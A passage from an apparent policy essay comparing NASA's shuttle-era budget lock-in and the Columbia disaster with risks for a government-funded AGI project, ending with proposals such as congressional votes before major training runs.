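Conversely, the government could keep paying for an AGI project that no longer had a good reason to exist. The shuttle flew until 2011, and Logsdon describes it and the space station as expensive mortgages on NASA's budget that left little money for exploration. In 2010, with the shuttle about to retire, Congress told NASA to build a large new rocket, using the shuttle's existing contracts and workforce where practicable. This preserved skills as well as jobs, but favoured old suppliers and designs. The rocket first flew in 2022, about six years late.

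A programme that survives without enough money can become dangerous. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the investigators, who included Logsdon, described NASA as "straining to do too much with too little". An AGI project in the same position might keep its models running while cutting the staff who monitor them.

Jobs might protect an AGI project less than they protected NASA. Building a data centre employs many people for a year or two, but running one takes far fewer, and many communities don't want one nearby. The project's suppliers of chips, power and buildings would have stronger reasons to lobby for it, especially if the government had signed contracts as long as Anthropic's.

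Researchers might also propose a larger model simply because that was what their organisation knew how to build. NASA's search for new work mostly cost money, but a laboratory that kept making more capable models to justify its budget could create a new danger. Congress could require a vote before each major training run. It could also set a date for funding for new models to expire, while continuing to fund security.
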